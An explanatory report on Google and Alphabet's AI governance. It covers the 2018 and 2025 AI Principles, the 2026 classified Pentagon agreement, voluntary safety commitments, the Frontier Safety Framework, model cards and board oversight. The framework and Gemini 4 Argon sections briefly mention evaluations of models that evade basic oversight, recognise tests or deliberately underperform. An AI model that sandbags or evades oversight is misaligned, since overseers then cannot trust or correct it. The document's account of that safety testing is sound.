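# Google and Alphabet on AI: principles, safety commitments, oversight and lobbying

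## The AI Principles and Google's military work, 2018 to 2026

Alphabet Inc. is an American holding company. Its largest subsidiary, Google LLC, runs the search engine, YouTube, the Android operating system and a cloud computing business; smaller ones include the robotaxi company Waymo and the drug-discovery company Isomorphic Labs. Google bought the London laboratory DeepMind in 2014 and merged it with its own research group, Google Brain, in 2023. The combined laboratory, Google DeepMind, builds the Gemini family of AI models, which Google puts into its products and sells to other organisations. Sundar Pichai is chief executive of both Alphabet and Google. Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's co-founder, led the laboratory until August 2026, when Koray Kavukcuoglu took over its daily running and the development of Gemini, reporting to Pichai, as Fortune (2026) reported. Some of the company's promises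 about AI are voluntary commitments, meaning public promises to a government that no law obliges it to keep. Its AI Principles, which it issued in 2018 and rewrote in 2025, are looser still, because they are a statement of company policy to the public that Google can change when it likes.

### Project Maven and the text of 2018

The Principles grew out of a dispute over one military contract. In September 2017 Google joined Project Maven, a programme of the Pentagon (the US Department of Defense) that used AI to analyse drone footage. Diane Greene, then chief executive of Google Cloud, called the work "low-res object identification" in *Incorporating Google's AI Principles into Google Cloud* (2018) and said that its overarching aim was to save lives. Many of the company's engineers feared that the software would pick out people to kill. According to an account republished by the AI Now Institute,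 the protest grew after one of them, Liz Fong-Jones, drew attention to the project in an internal blog post. More than 4,600 employees signed a petition against the contract and at least 13 resigned, according to TechSpot. Google partly gave way, and Greene wrote that it would honour the existing contract but not seek follow-on work.

On 7 June 2018, the day of Greene's post, Pichai published the AI Principles and described them as "concrete standards" that would govern research, products and business decisions. The text that Google issued has seven objectives. AI should benefit society, avoid unfair bias, be safe, answer to people, respect privacy, meet high scientific standards, and go only to uses that fit the other principles. To judge such uses Google promised to weigh a technology's primary purpose and likely use, its uniqueness, its scale, and the nature of Google's own part in the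 work, from general-purpose tools at one end to custom solutions at the other. Then came four areas in which Google would not "design or deploy" AI:

1. Applications that "cause or are likely to cause overall harm". If the risk of harm was material, Google would go ahead only if it believed "that the benefits substantially outweigh the risks", and would add safety constraints.
2. Weapons, along with anything else if its "principal purpose or implementation is to cause or directly facilitate injury to people".
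3. Tools that "gather or use information for surveillance violating internationally accepted norms".
4. Any technology whose purpose "contravenes widely accepted principles of international law and human rights".

Pichai wrote that Google was not developing AI for weapons but would keep working with governments and armed forces on much else, such as search and rescue, healthcare for veterans, recruitment, training and cybersecurity.

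Early readers quickly found weaknesses in the principles. Peter Asaro, a media scholar who had co-written an academics' letter against Google's military work, thought the weapons pledge "really strong" but the surveillance clause too loose. Stanford CIS's *Google just released a set of ethical principles* quotes him asking, "Who and what dictates the norm?" Kelleher (2018), in *Google Makes a Vague Pledge to Limit Work on Artificial Intelligence*, also doubted the weapons clause, because it was unclear which weapons the "principal purpose" test would cover. A later copy of the text, Google's *AI Principles*, lacks Pichai's sentence on other military work and ends with a warning that the list of prohibited areas "may evolve".

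### The revision of February 2025

On 4 February 2025, James Manyika, a senior vice-president at Google, and Hassabis announced a new version of the AI Principles in *Responsible AI*, a blog post that also presented an update to the Frontier Safety Framework, the company's procedure for testing its strongest models. Three tenets replaced the seven objectives: bold innovation, responsible development and deployment, and collaborative progress. The new version dropped the list of prohibited areas, but parts of the list's wording survived elsewhere.

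| Subject | 2018 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons | Prohibited, under the "principal purpose or implementation" test | No equivalent |
| Surveillance | Prohibited if it violates internationally accepted norms | No equivalent |
| Overall harm | Prohibited area | Testing, monitoring and safeguards to "mitigate unintended or harmful outcomes" |
| International law and human rights | Prohibited if a technology's purpose contravenes them | Google's work will "stay consistent with" them |
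| Benefits and risks | With a material risk of harm, go ahead only if benefits substantially outweigh risks | Assess whether benefits substantially outweigh risks |
| Kind of work | General-purpose or custom: a factor to weigh | Bespoke or general-purpose: a factor to weigh |
| Human control | "Appropriate human direction and control" | "Appropriate human oversight, due diligence, and feedback mechanisms" |

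The row on benefits and risks matters more than it may seem to. In 2018, comparing the two was a condition for going ahead, alongside outright bans on weapons and some surveillance. The 2025 version removed those bans and made the comparison a way of evaluating each piece of work, so Google's decisions about what work to take on now depend almost entirely on it.

Manyika and Hassabis argued that AI had grown from a niche research topic into a technology as pervasive as the mobile phone, and that the G7, the International Organization for Standardization and several democracies had published their own frameworks. They also pointed to a global competition for leadership in AI, and wrote that democracies should lead and that companies and governments with democratic values should work together to build AI that "supports national security". In an interview for Axios' *Google's Hassabis explains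 shift on military use of AI* (2025), Hassabis said that capable models were now widely available and in large part "commoditized", and that Google was duty bound to help where it was "uniquely suited". These claims are hard to reconcile, because other companies can also supply a commodity. Hassabis still opposed lethal autonomous weapons, and he trusted Google's internal committees to handle the hard cases.

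Three US senators, Edward Markey, Jeffrey Merkley and Peter Welch, complained in a letter from Senator Markey's office (2025) that the blog post never mentioned the deletion. They asked Pichai whether Google was developing anything that one could call a weapon, and how it would uphold the vaguer promises that remained. The American privacy group EPIC, in *Google Rolls Back Responsible AI Principles* (2025), objected that "imprecise commitments" had replaced limits. The DeepMind researcher Alex Turner later made a harsher objection in *Why I left Google DeepMind* (2026). Hassabis had told staff that nothing had changed about Google's principles, and Turner answered that a principle is something one commits to in advance, so as not to talk oneself out of it when the benefits look large. By that standard, Turner is right about the weapons and surveillance clauses, because Google dropped them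 and kept only a procedure for deciding.

### The classified agreement of 2026

Google had begun to rebuild its defence business well before the revision. In December 2022 it won a share of the Pentagon's $9 billion Joint Warfighting Cloud Capability contract, and in December 2025 the Pentagon launched GenAI.mil, an unclassified service that runs on Gemini, according to The Next Web's *Google signed the Pentagon’s classified AI deal*. But on 11 February 2026 Google told the government that it was leaving a $100 million Pentagon prize contest for technology to turn a commander's spoken orders into instructions for swarms of autonomous drones. It had advanced in the contest and gave "resourcing" as its reason for leaving. The Next Web relayed that Bloomberg had reviewed records showing the decision followed an internal ethics review.

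By then, the Pentagon was pressing AI companies to allow "all lawful uses" of their models. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, refused to drop its restrictions on mass domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. The Pentagon declared the company a "supply-chain risk" and told the military and its contractors to stop using its products, and Anthropic sued.

Google employees tried to stop the company from accepting what Anthropic had refused. On 27 April 2026 they asked Pichai to turn down classified military work. AFP's *600 Google staff urge CEO to reject classified military AI contract* (2026) puts their number at more than 600, including over 20 directors and vice-presidents; other outlets counted 560 or 580. The organisers said that Google had proposed contract language against mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. They thought it unenforceable because Pentagon policy bars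 outsiders from imposing controls on its AI systems and nobody at Google can watch what happens on a classified network.

Google signed at four o'clock that afternoon, according to a person familiar with the matter cited in Bloomberg's *Google Signs Deal to Allow AI in Classified Military Work* (2026). Few details are confirmed. A Pentagon official confirmed the agreement, and a Google spokesperson confirmed that the company had amended its existing contract and that the amendment included API access, which lets the Pentagon's own software send requests to Google's models. On 1 May the Pentagon named Google among eight companies with agreements for classified networks, according to EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Resignations Put Pentagon AI Oversight Under Scrutiny* (2026).

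The terms themselves are known only from reports, chiefly in The Information, a technology news site. By these accounts:

- The Pentagon may use the models for "any lawful government purpose".
- The system "is not intended for, and should not be used for" mass surveillance at home, nor for autonomous weapons and their target selection unless there is "appropriate human oversight and control".
- Google will adjust its safety settings and filters when the government asks.
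- Google gets no right "to control or veto lawful Government operational decision-making".

Reuters could not confirm The Information's account. The Financial Times' *Google told staff it is ‘proud’ of Pentagon AI contract* gives it some support, citing people familiar with the terms who described the lawful-purpose wording and the missing veto in much the same way.

If the reports are right, the limits on surveillance and weapons are statements of intent. Charlie Bullock, a lawyer at the research group LawAI, told Nolan (2026), in *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts*, that Google would have to remove a technical safeguard that blocked something the government lawfully wanted to do. According to Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026), OpenAI, which had signed a similar deal, says it keeps "full discretion" over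 its safety mechanisms. The comparison is provisional because OpenAI has published only part of its contract and Bullock warned that other parts might undo its assurances.

Kent Walker, Alphabet's president of global affairs, defended the agreement in a memo to staff the next day. In the memo, which the Financial Times quoted, he wrote that Google had "proudly worked with defence departments since Google's earliest days" and that its earlier classified work had included cybersecurity, diplomatic translation and veterans' healthcare. He agreed that AI was not appropriate for domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight. He added that governments already run open-source AI on their own systems for purposes including national security. This does not fully answer the staff's objection that Google could neither see nor stop misuse of Gemini on a classified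 network. The existence of other models shows at most that misuse could happen without Google.

Turner resigned after spending two months on the matter and writing a 25-page proposal with contract terms and a review body. Hassabis had passed the proposal to two senior policy staff, who by Turner's account never evaluated it. René Mayrhofer, a director of Android security, also left, and TechRadar's *'Google Management Has Lost Its Moral Compass'* takes its title from his letter to colleagues. The DeepMind research engineer Sofia Liguori followed in October 2026. *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* (Biddle, 2026) reports that she left over current military contracts, not fears of an AI apocalypse. She said in an interview for *Sofia Liguori, la fisica italiana che ha lasciato Google* (Tundo, 2026) that in war the speed and quantity of data turn human review into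 a formality. The contract reportedly calls for "appropriate human oversight" without defining it, which does not address that problem.

Fortune (2026) reported in May that members of the Communication Workers Union at DeepMind had voted by 98% for a bid to end the US and Israeli militaries' use of Google's AI.

Google's main contract with Israel is Project Nimbus, a $1.2 billion agreement from 2021 under which Google and Amazon supply cloud computing to the Israeli government. Google says that ministries use its commercial cloud under its ordinary terms of service, and that the work is not aimed at sensitive or classified military tasks involving weapons or intelligence. Critics, including employees Google fired after sit-in protests in 2024, say the company cannot check how a government at war uses general-purpose computing.

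### Would the 2018 text have forbidden the agreement?

If the reported terms are accurate, much of the 2018 wording would still have favoured Google. The weapons clause depended on a technology's "principal purpose", and Gemini's is not to hurt anyone, since the same models draft emails and write code. Google had also promised to consider how general-purpose a technology was, and the Pentagon is buying access to a general-purpose commercial product. Pichai's sentence on other military work did not exclude classified networks, and Greene conceded at the time that Google could not control every downstream use of its technology. Google's practice supports this reading, since it took its share of the $9 billion cloud contract in 2022, while the weapons clause was in force.

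The words "or implementation" count against this, because the clause also covered technology whose implementation is to cause or directly facilitate injury. A harmless general model could therefore fall under it once somebody built it into a system for choosing targets. Google's handling of Maven supports this reading. Object recognition is also a general technique, and Greene said the aim was to save lives, yet Google gave up the follow-on work and announced that it would not support AI for "weaponized systems". Turner adds that the Principles led Google to drop a bid for a $10 billion Pentagon contract later in 2018.

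The surveillance clause raises a different problem for Google because it was based on international norms, whereas the 2026 agreement is based on what the law allows. Legal experts cited by Nolan say US law lets agencies buy personal data from brokers and feed it to AI systems, which in practice amounts to mass surveillance of Americans. Such a use could be lawful and still violate international norms, but Asaro's 2018 question about what those norms are weakens the critics' case. The 2018 text also required Google to weigh benefits against risks wherever the risk of harm was material. Turner doubts that Google can do this at all for uses it will never learn about.

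Selling Gemini to the Pentagon, even for classified work, would probably have complied with the 2018 Principles. The reported terms would have been harder to justify, mainly because they commit Google to adjust its safety filters at the government's request. When a customer uses a model through an API to select a target, Google can say that the customer did the deploying. But if Google loosens a filter because it blocks target selection, Google itself has adapted the model to a use that directly facilitates injury. A commitment to make such changes on request is hard to reconcile with the weapons clause. The same contract could have complied if it had set binding limits and left out that commitment. Either way, Google would have been the only judge, since the Principles gave outsiders no means of enforcing them.

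The problem almost disappears under the 2025 text. The drone contest required custom work on a weapon, while the April agreement required access to a general product. That distinction still holds and explains both of Google's decisions.

### Why staff pressure worked in 2018 and failed in 2026

The employees who protested against Maven in 2018 had some time, and the contract was small, worth a few million dollars according to The Next Web. Management could satisfy them by not renewing it. In 2026, protesters opposed the extension of a $200 million contract, part of a business Google had spent years building, and Google signed on the day their letter appeared. Many employees did not know there was anything to protest. One DeepMind researcher told Nolan that the company had never clearly told them about the negotiations or the signing.

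By then, Google could also refuse its employees' demands more easily. Laura Nolan, who resigned from Google over Maven (and is not the reporter of the same surname), blames layoffs and cost-cutting across the industry. She also says that Google made organising harder after Maven by shutting down many internal mailing lists and its internal social network. The open letter eventually gathered about a thousand signatures, compared with 4,600 in 2018.

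By then, refusing the Pentagon had consequences, as Anthropic had just found out, and OpenAI, xAI, Nvidia, Microsoft and Amazon all agreed to terms similar to Google's. But fear of the Pentagon cannot fully explain Google's decision, because the company deleted its weapons clause a year before the Pentagon acted against Anthropic. According to TechSpot, Hassabis told staff early in 2026 that he was comfortable with the company's position because it made sense to help elected governments with cybersecurity and biosecurity. When staff pressed management in 2018, Google had no settled policy on military AI. Eight years later it had one, and it had removed the rule that staff might have appealed to.

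Turner had expected mass protest to fail and instead counted on a few researchers whom Google could not replace, especially Jeff Dean, its chief scientist. Dean had signed a pledge against lethal autonomous weapons in 2018, and about 250 colleagues signed a petition to him. He signed a court brief supporting Anthropic, but Turner infers from the contract's weak terms that he never threatened to leave over it, so the theory that such researchers could sway Google was not tested. Dean left in August 2026 to found a company, and no public evidence connects his departure with the agreement. The earlier protest did later affect how some Pentagon officials saw Google. According to a New York Times report that Turner quotes, they were reluctant in March 2026 to rely on the company because it had once withdrawn from Maven.

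## Google's safety commitments to governments and its record in keeping them

Since 2023, Google has made four sets of AI safety promises to governments, in addition to the AI Principles it addressed to the public. Two are voluntary commitments made during the Biden administration, and a third is an accord with the Trump administration. The fourth is a European code that is optional to sign but rests on a binding law, so it is the only one of the four backed by a regulator that can impose fines.

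### The White House commitments of 2023

On 21 July 2023 Google and six other companies, among them OpenAI, Microsoft and Meta, made eight commitments to the White House:

1. Have people inside and outside the company attack the models to find their dangers (red-teaming).
2. Share information about risks with governments and other companies.
3. Protect unreleased model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, from theft.
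4. Reward outsiders who find and report flaws.
5. Help users to recognise AI-generated sound and images.
6. Report publicly on what models can do, their limits and their proper uses.
7. Research the risks of AI to society.
8. Build AI that helps with society's greatest challenges.

The text set no deadlines and named nobody to check compliance. The companies did promise to publish a report on every significant new public release that would include the safety tests they had run.

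Later that year, Google published its own account of its progress, *Fulfilling the Voluntary Industry Commitments on AI*, which lists activities under each heading. For information-sharing, Google had helped to found the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that works on safety standards. For labelling, it had launched a test version of SynthID, a tool that watermarks AI-generated images. It had also joined a public red-teaming event with more than 2,000 participants and widened its rewards for reporting flaws to cover AI. The entry on public reporting is weaker because its most recent example is a midyear update on how Google was applying its AI Principles, which covers the company's practices and not any particular model.

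### The Seoul commitments of 2024

In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, Google and 15 other companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Each promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. The framework had to define thresholds at which a model's risks would become intolerable and explain how the company would keep the risks below them. Each company also promised not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risks below those thresholds. The signatories agreed to be open about how they carried out these commitments, except where openness would increase risk or reveal commercial secrets to a degree disproportionate to the public benefit.

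Google met the Seoul deadline for publishing a safety framework. Google DeepMind (2024) had published its first Frontier Safety Framework on 17 May 2024, days before the summit, and aimed to have it fully working by early 2025. Google DeepMind (2025) published a second version on 4 February 2025 and reported that it had already applied the framework to Gemini 2.0. The Seoul text did not assign an outside body to judge whether a company's framework was good enough or whether the company followed it.

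### The European code of 2025

The European Union's AI Act places legal duties on companies that make general-purpose models. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025, gives them a way to show that they comply. Google said on 30 July that it would sign the code, though Meta refused. Alphabet's Kent Walker warned, however, that departures from EU copyright law, slower approvals and demands that exposed trade secrets could hold back AI in Europe.

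The code's safety chapter requires developers of the most capable models to write a safety framework, assess each model, report serious incidents, and send the Commission's AI Office a report on each model by the time it goes on the market. These duties took effect on 2 August 2025, and the Act set 2 August 2026 as the date from which the Commission could enforce them with fines. The AI Office therefore has the information and the power to hold Google to this promise. Outsiders have much less information because the full reports go to the regulator.

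The code seems to have influenced what Google publishes. It requires every signatory to assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of control over AI. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) has a chapter or sub-chapter on each.

### The White House Accord of 2026

President Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. Robles (2026) reports in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* that the vice-president praised working with AI companies instead of regulating them. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* describes four layers of oversight: internal controls, checks by the company's own staff, checks by outside auditors, and scrutiny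 by the board.

The accord had no deadlines until 3 December, when the six companies met the administration's AI task force. Faisal (2026) reports in *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* that by 31 December each company must form an internal team to monitor the safety of its models and hire an external auditor to do the same. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, also reports a January date for board reviews. Google does not appear to have named its auditor yet.

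Auditors normally check a company against a standard, but the companies will hire auditors a month before the standards for controls are due. The companies also choose the auditors themselves. Faisal notes that missing a deadline carries no penalty, although the White House is considering whether to give the accord legal force, according to Open Magazine.

An executive order of June 2026 set up a separate, voluntary process through which the government can test powerful models before their public release. PPC Land reports that an earlier draft allowed 90 days for this and that the signed order cut the period to 30 after industry objected. The government has kept the detailed framework private. Fortune (2026) cites reports that during the review a company must hold the model in a high-security environment and limit its own employees' access.

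Google said it was using the voluntary process for Carbon, its second Gemini 4 model, according to *Gemini 4 Carbon*, a software directory entry by TrustList. Google announced Carbon on 28 October and at first gave it only to selected cybersecurity defenders. It wanted to gather feedback and improve its safeguards, according to Franzen (2026) in *Google unveils Gemini 4 Carbon, retaking the world's no. 1 spot*. Google made the model generally available 13 days later, as Kavukcuoglu (2026) announced in *Gemini 4 Carbon is now available*. Nobody has said publicly when the government received the model or what it found.

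### How the Frontier Safety Framework works

Google turns these promises into a procedure in its Frontier Safety Framework. Google DeepMind lists four versions, the latest being 3.1, dated 17 April 2026.

**Setting thresholds.** Google starts from ways in which a model could lead to severe harm and works out the least a model would have to be able to do to make each one possible. That minimum is Critical Capability Level. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) defines five, each with a recommended level of security for the model's weights:

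| Risk | A model reaches the level if it | Security level |
|---|---|---|
| CBRN weapons | Helps people with low to medium resources enough to add expected harm on a severe scale | 2+ |
| Cyberattacks | Helps with high-impact attacks enough to add expected harm on a severe scale | 2+ |
| Harmful manipulation (exploratory) | Can change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings enough to add expected harm on a severe scale | 2+ |
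| AI research: acceleration | Has already helped to speed up AI progress substantially beyond historical rates | 3 |
| AI research: automation | Can do all the work of any Google team that improves AI capabilities, at about the same cost | 4 |

The security levels follow a scale from RAND, an American research institute. Google added Level 2+, which has extra protection against insiders and well-funded criminals. Version 3.1 also introduced lower thresholds, called Tracked Capability Levels, for significant but not severe harm. One covers CBRN weapons. Another applies when a model's situational awareness and ability to evade basic oversight are strong enough that Google cannot rule out the model "significantly undermining human control".

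Before first releasing a new frontier model outside the company, Google runs early-warning evaluations to see how close the model comes to each critical level. Testers give the model tools and extra computing power, because users will do the same. Google also sets alert thresholds below the critical levels, so that it gets a warning before a model reaches a critical level between full assessments. A later version of a model needs a new full assessment only if it is meaningfully more capable and Google believes the gain could undermine its earlier reasons for accepting the risk.

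When a model sets off an alert, Google assesses how close the model is to the critical level and draws up a plan. The plan usually consists of safeguards such as training the model to refuse, monitoring its use, verifying users and closing accounts. If Google concludes that the model is still far from the critical level and its risks remain acceptable, the plan may include changing the alert threshold. For a model that has reached a critical level, Google must also write a safety case, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that the remaining risk is acceptable.

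**Deciding on release.** A model may be released only if an "appropriate governance function" inside Google reviews the remaining risk and finds it acceptable. The framework does not identify this body, and its section on governance is one paragraph long. For misuse risks, the review of safeguards covers only releases outside the company. For risks from AI research and from models acting against their makers' intentions, it also covers high-risk use inside Google.

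The reviewers may take competitors into account. If another company already offers an equally capable model with weak safeguards, Google can conclude that releasing its own adds little risk. It can also judge its security adequate if it matches what others apply to comparable models. This reasoning has some merit, because withholding one model does little good when criminals can use another just as easily. But under the Seoul commitments, companies were supposed to say in advance what risk would be intolerable, and Google's rule allows that limit to loosen as rivals become more careless. If every developer reasoned this way, they would all end up following the standard of the least careful one.

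Google "aims" to share relevant information with government authorities after a model reaches a critical level, if the model poses an "unmitigated and material risk" to public safety.

### Gemini 4 Argon and the research thresholds

Google's October 2026 report on Gemini 4 Argon shows how the two thresholds for AI research work in practice. These thresholds need different evidence from the others. Tests for weapons or hacking have to allow for outsiders who might try harder than Google's testers to get dangerous help from a model. Google does not expect anyone to put much more effort than it does into using its models for AI research, so it can look at its own progress as well as test scores.

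Google reports "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D", which would put Argon below the acceleration threshold. It also reports that some parts of the research are becoming automated while people remain involved. That falls short of the automation threshold, which requires a model to replace an entire team. On these findings, Google would not have to write a safety case for Argon under either research threshold, or apply the stricter security that goes with them.

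Both conclusions depend on evidence that only Google holds in full. The framework gives no number for a "substantial" acceleration, so two honest assessors could disagree about whether the same figures meet the threshold. A model reaches the acceleration threshold only after research has sped up, so any advance warning has to come from the lower alert threshold.

Google's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026) reports that the model reached the alert threshold for cyberattacks but not the critical level. Google's models have since become much better at cyberattacks. TrustList reports that in Google's own tests, with safeguards switched off, Carbon scored 88.2% on SEC-bench Pro and 54.8% on ExploitGym, two security benchmarks. Such scores cannot establish whether a model has reached the cyber threshold, which depends on how much more harm attackers could do with the model than without it.

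Google gives vetted defenders access to Gemini 4 models before anyone else through its Fairwind Program. *Google Launches Gemini 4 Argon With Guardrail-Free Access for Vetted Defenders* (Kovacs, 2026) describes the first such release. A footnote in the framework allows Google to skip the full assessment for low-risk releases, such as those to a few trusted testers, if its reviewers accept the remaining risk. It is not publicly known whether Google used this exception for Argon. Defenders have good reason to want a model that does not refuse to discuss attacks, but in such a release Google has to rely on vetting users to prevent much of the misuse that safeguards would normally prevent.

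### The missing model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro

The best-known complaint against Google is that it was late to publish the model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro. A model card describes how a model was made, its intended use, its test results and its limits. On 25 March 2025 Google released the model to the public as "experimental", without a card. On 2 April a spokesperson told Fortune (2025) that Google had tested the model before release and that a report was "forthcoming", but a week later there was still no card. Fortune pointed to the 2023 promise to report publicly on new models and to the similar promise in Seoul to disclose capabilities, limits and the results of risk assessments.

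The short card appeared on 16 April, 22 days after the release. In *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025), Google put off the detailed technical report until the 2.5 series became generally available and promised separate reports on dangerous capabilities "at regular cadences, including one coming soon". By 9 May Google had removed that promise from the card's introduction, which now said the company might update its cards from time to time.

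Kevin Bankston, an AI governance specialist at the Center for Democracy and Technology, called the card "meager" and "worrisome". A spokesperson told Fortune that Google would publish a fuller safety report "once per model family". Bankston worried that this would leave out later versions tuned for tasks such as coding or cybersecurity, which can behave very differently from the original.

In August 2025, TIME reported on an open letter in which 60 British parliamentarians accused Google of breaking the Seoul commitments. The letter, organised by the campaign group PauseAI, asked Google to treat a model as deployed once the public can use it, to publish a timetable for its safety reports, and to name the government agencies and other outsiders that test each model. Google answered that it was keeping its public commitments, including those from Seoul, and that Gemini 2.5 had been checked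 by outside testers, including the UK's AI Security Institute.

That reply did not address the timing. Google could have correctly said that neither text sets a deadline for reports. But the 2023 commitments cover every significant new public release, and a model that anyone can use is public even if it is labelled experimental. The thin content is stronger ground for complaint, because the 2023 text required reports to include safety evaluations, including those for dangerous capabilities where publishing them was responsible, and the April card left such results for later. A breach of the Seoul commitments is harder to prove because their exceptions for risk and commercial secrecy are broad.

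### Reports on later models

Google has mostly published its model cards on time since then. Google DeepMind's *Model cards* dates the card for Gemini 3 Pro to 18 November 2025 and the one for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 19 February 2026, the days Google released the models. In November 2025 Google also published a separate *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) on that model's results against the thresholds. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz still objected, in his newsletter thezvi, that Google had not named the outside organisations that tested the model, which meant nobody could ask them to confirm what Google said.

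The Argon report is much fuller than the card that started the dispute. It has more than 90 pages, with sections on outside testing for weapons, cyberattacks and manipulation, and on whether the model recognises tests and deliberately underperforms. Google published it on 13 October 2026 with a post by two of its safety and security leads, *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026). Selected defenders had been getting the model since about 1 October. TrustList's dates suggest that wider release came at about the same time as the report, so Google was on time by the parliamentarians' definition of deployment.

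It is less clear whether Google published a model card for Carbon. Carbon reached the first defenders in the week of 28 October, and Google DeepMind's list of model cards had no entry for it when its newest entry was dated 5 November. Google may have added one for the general release on 10 November.

### Outside scores

The broadest test of the 2023 promises is *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), by Jennifer Wang, Kayla Huang, Kevin Klyman and Rishi Bommasani. They turned the eight commitments into a detailed scoring scheme and applied it to what 16 companies had disclosed. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, so Google scored lower, and the average was a little over half. Companies did worst on protecting model weights, where most scored zero. The scores reflect only what a company makes public, so a firm with strong but secret security would score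 badly.

The Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, has independent experts grade companies on their safety practices. Google DeepMind got a C-minus in July 2025 and a C that December, when Anthropic and OpenAI each got a C-plus. One indicator from the July assessment, Future of Life Institute's *Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), helps explain the gap. It rated Google's reporting on biological and chemical risks for Gemini 2.5 Pro as moderately detailed, and rated Anthropic's for Claude 4 Opus, which covered more than ten evaluations, as highly detailed.

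## Who oversees AI risk: internal reviews, the board and shareholders

Google itself judges whether a model's remaining risk is acceptable and whether a contract fits the AI Principles. Staff reviewers make many of these decisions. They answer to senior managers, who answer to Alphabet's board of directors, which in principle answers to the shareholders who elect it.

### Reviews before a release

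Google outlines its reviews in its *Progress Report* (2026), the latest of its annual reports on responsible AI. A new Gemini model goes to Google DeepMind's Launch Review forum, which approves model releases. Products built on a model instead go through a central review by risk experts and through forums for particular kinds of application. Before either review, staff test the system against Google's content policies and, for the strongest models, the Frontier Safety Framework. One of Google's red teams ran more than 350 exercises in 2025.

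The framework leaves release decisions to an unnamed body, which is probably the Launch Review forum, at least for new models. Google describes the forum in only part of a sentence, without disclosing who sits on it, whether safety staff can block a release, or how often the forum has refused or delayed one. The forum is part of the laboratory that builds the models, so the reviewers can easily consult the people who know a model best, but outsiders cannot tell how free the reviewers are to disagree with those who want to release it.

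Google is more open about outside testing, and names Apollo Research, Vaultis and Dreadnode among the evaluators of Gemini 3. This partly addresses Mowshowitz's complaint that nobody knew whom to ask.

The reviews Google describes apply to launches, which leaves a larger gap around contracts. A sale such as the Pentagon agreement can give a customer new access to a model without a launch. Google reportedly conducted an ethics review before withdrawing from the drone-swarm contest, but its account of launch reviews does not explain who conducts such reviews of deals or who can overrule them.

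### Checks that Google dissolved or moved

Several earlier checks on Google's AI work did not last. In March 2019 Google announced an external advisory council on AI ethics, then dissolved it about a week later after employees protested against one member, the president of the conservative Heritage Foundation. In December 2020 Timnit Gebru, who co-led Google's Ethical AI research team, left in a dispute over a paper on the risks of large language models. She says Google fired her, while Google said she had resigned. Two months later Google dismissed the team's other leader, Margaret Mitchell, for moving files out of the company. She had been searching her correspondence for evidence of how Google had treated Gebru. In early 2024 Google split up the Responsible Innovation team, which had checked projects against the AI Principles, and moved most of its members to the department that handles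 abuse of Google's products.

DIGITIMES's *Google moves AI safety team into global affairs in DeepMind overhaul* (2026) reported in late August that Google was moving its AI responsibility team out of DeepMind in early September and into global affairs, closer to the company's lobbying and public policy work. This latest change affects about 90 people. Some inside Google worried that the team would lose independence and find it harder to spot risks and cybersecurity threats in new models. Blueprint for Free Speech's *Google shakeup sparks fears over AI safety* also reports a fear that the team would lose access.

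Leaving DeepMind could make the team more independent, because its managers would no longer be the people trying to release the next model. But its new department defends Google to governments, which gives that department its own reasons to prefer reassuring findings, and a team outside the laboratory may learn of problems later.

### The AGI Futures Council

The AGI Futures Council, whose members come from Google's senior management and Alphabet's board, sits between the launch reviews and the board. It makes recommendations to the board and management on the long-term opportunities and risks of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people at most intellectual work. The topics include technical safety, security, and national and international standards.

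The council can advise but, as Google describes it, cannot stop a release. Its members also belong to the two groups they advise, so it brings in no outside opinion. It may still be useful, because it gives directors a regular chance to discuss questions that a review of one product would never raise. Those questions may arise soon. When Hassabis became DeepMind's chair and Alphabet's chief scientist in August 2026, he called AGI "close at hand", according to *Alphabet AI Shakeup* (2026), a report by the Indian news agency ANI.

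### The board and its committees

Alphabet's board has ten members. Seven are independent under stock exchange rules, and the other three are Pichai and the founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin. Committees do much of the board's detailed work, and each has a charter that lists its duties.

In October 2025 Alphabet's board created a Risk and Compliance Committee to oversee legal, policy, reputational and operational risks. The committee can investigate any matter it chooses, with full access to the company's records and employees. Alphabet's *Notice of 2026 Annual Meeting of Shareholders and Proxy Statement* (2026) shows that it has the same three members as the Audit Committee. The new committee met once in the rest of 2025, and its members also met 13 times that year as the Audit Committee.

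Alphabet created the committee as part of settling a shareholder lawsuit over competition law. The suit was derivative, meaning that investors sued the directors on the company's behalf, and it alleged that the board had allowed anticompetitive behaviour in advertising, search and the Google Play app store. SHARE's *Notice of Exempt Solicitation* (2026), a letter to fellow investors from the Canadian Shareholder Association for Research and Education, reports that Alphabet agreed in 2025 to spend $500 million over ten years on compliance and to divide the work of the old Audit and Compliance Committee in two.

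When Alphabet rewrote the charters in October 2025 to make that division, it also removed oversight of civil and human rights from the Audit Committee's charter, according to SHARE. That duty had been in the charter since 2020, and SHARE says Alphabet did not add it to any other committee's charter.

### Should a charter name AI?

SHARE responded with a shareholder proposal, which became Proposal 12 at the 2026 annual meeting. It filed the proposal on behalf of the United Church of Canada's pension plan, together with the American fund manager Parnassus Investments and the Danish pension company PFA (SHARE, 2026). They wanted the Audit Committee's charter to include oversight of AI and its risks to human rights. The committee would have had to take significant matters to the full board.

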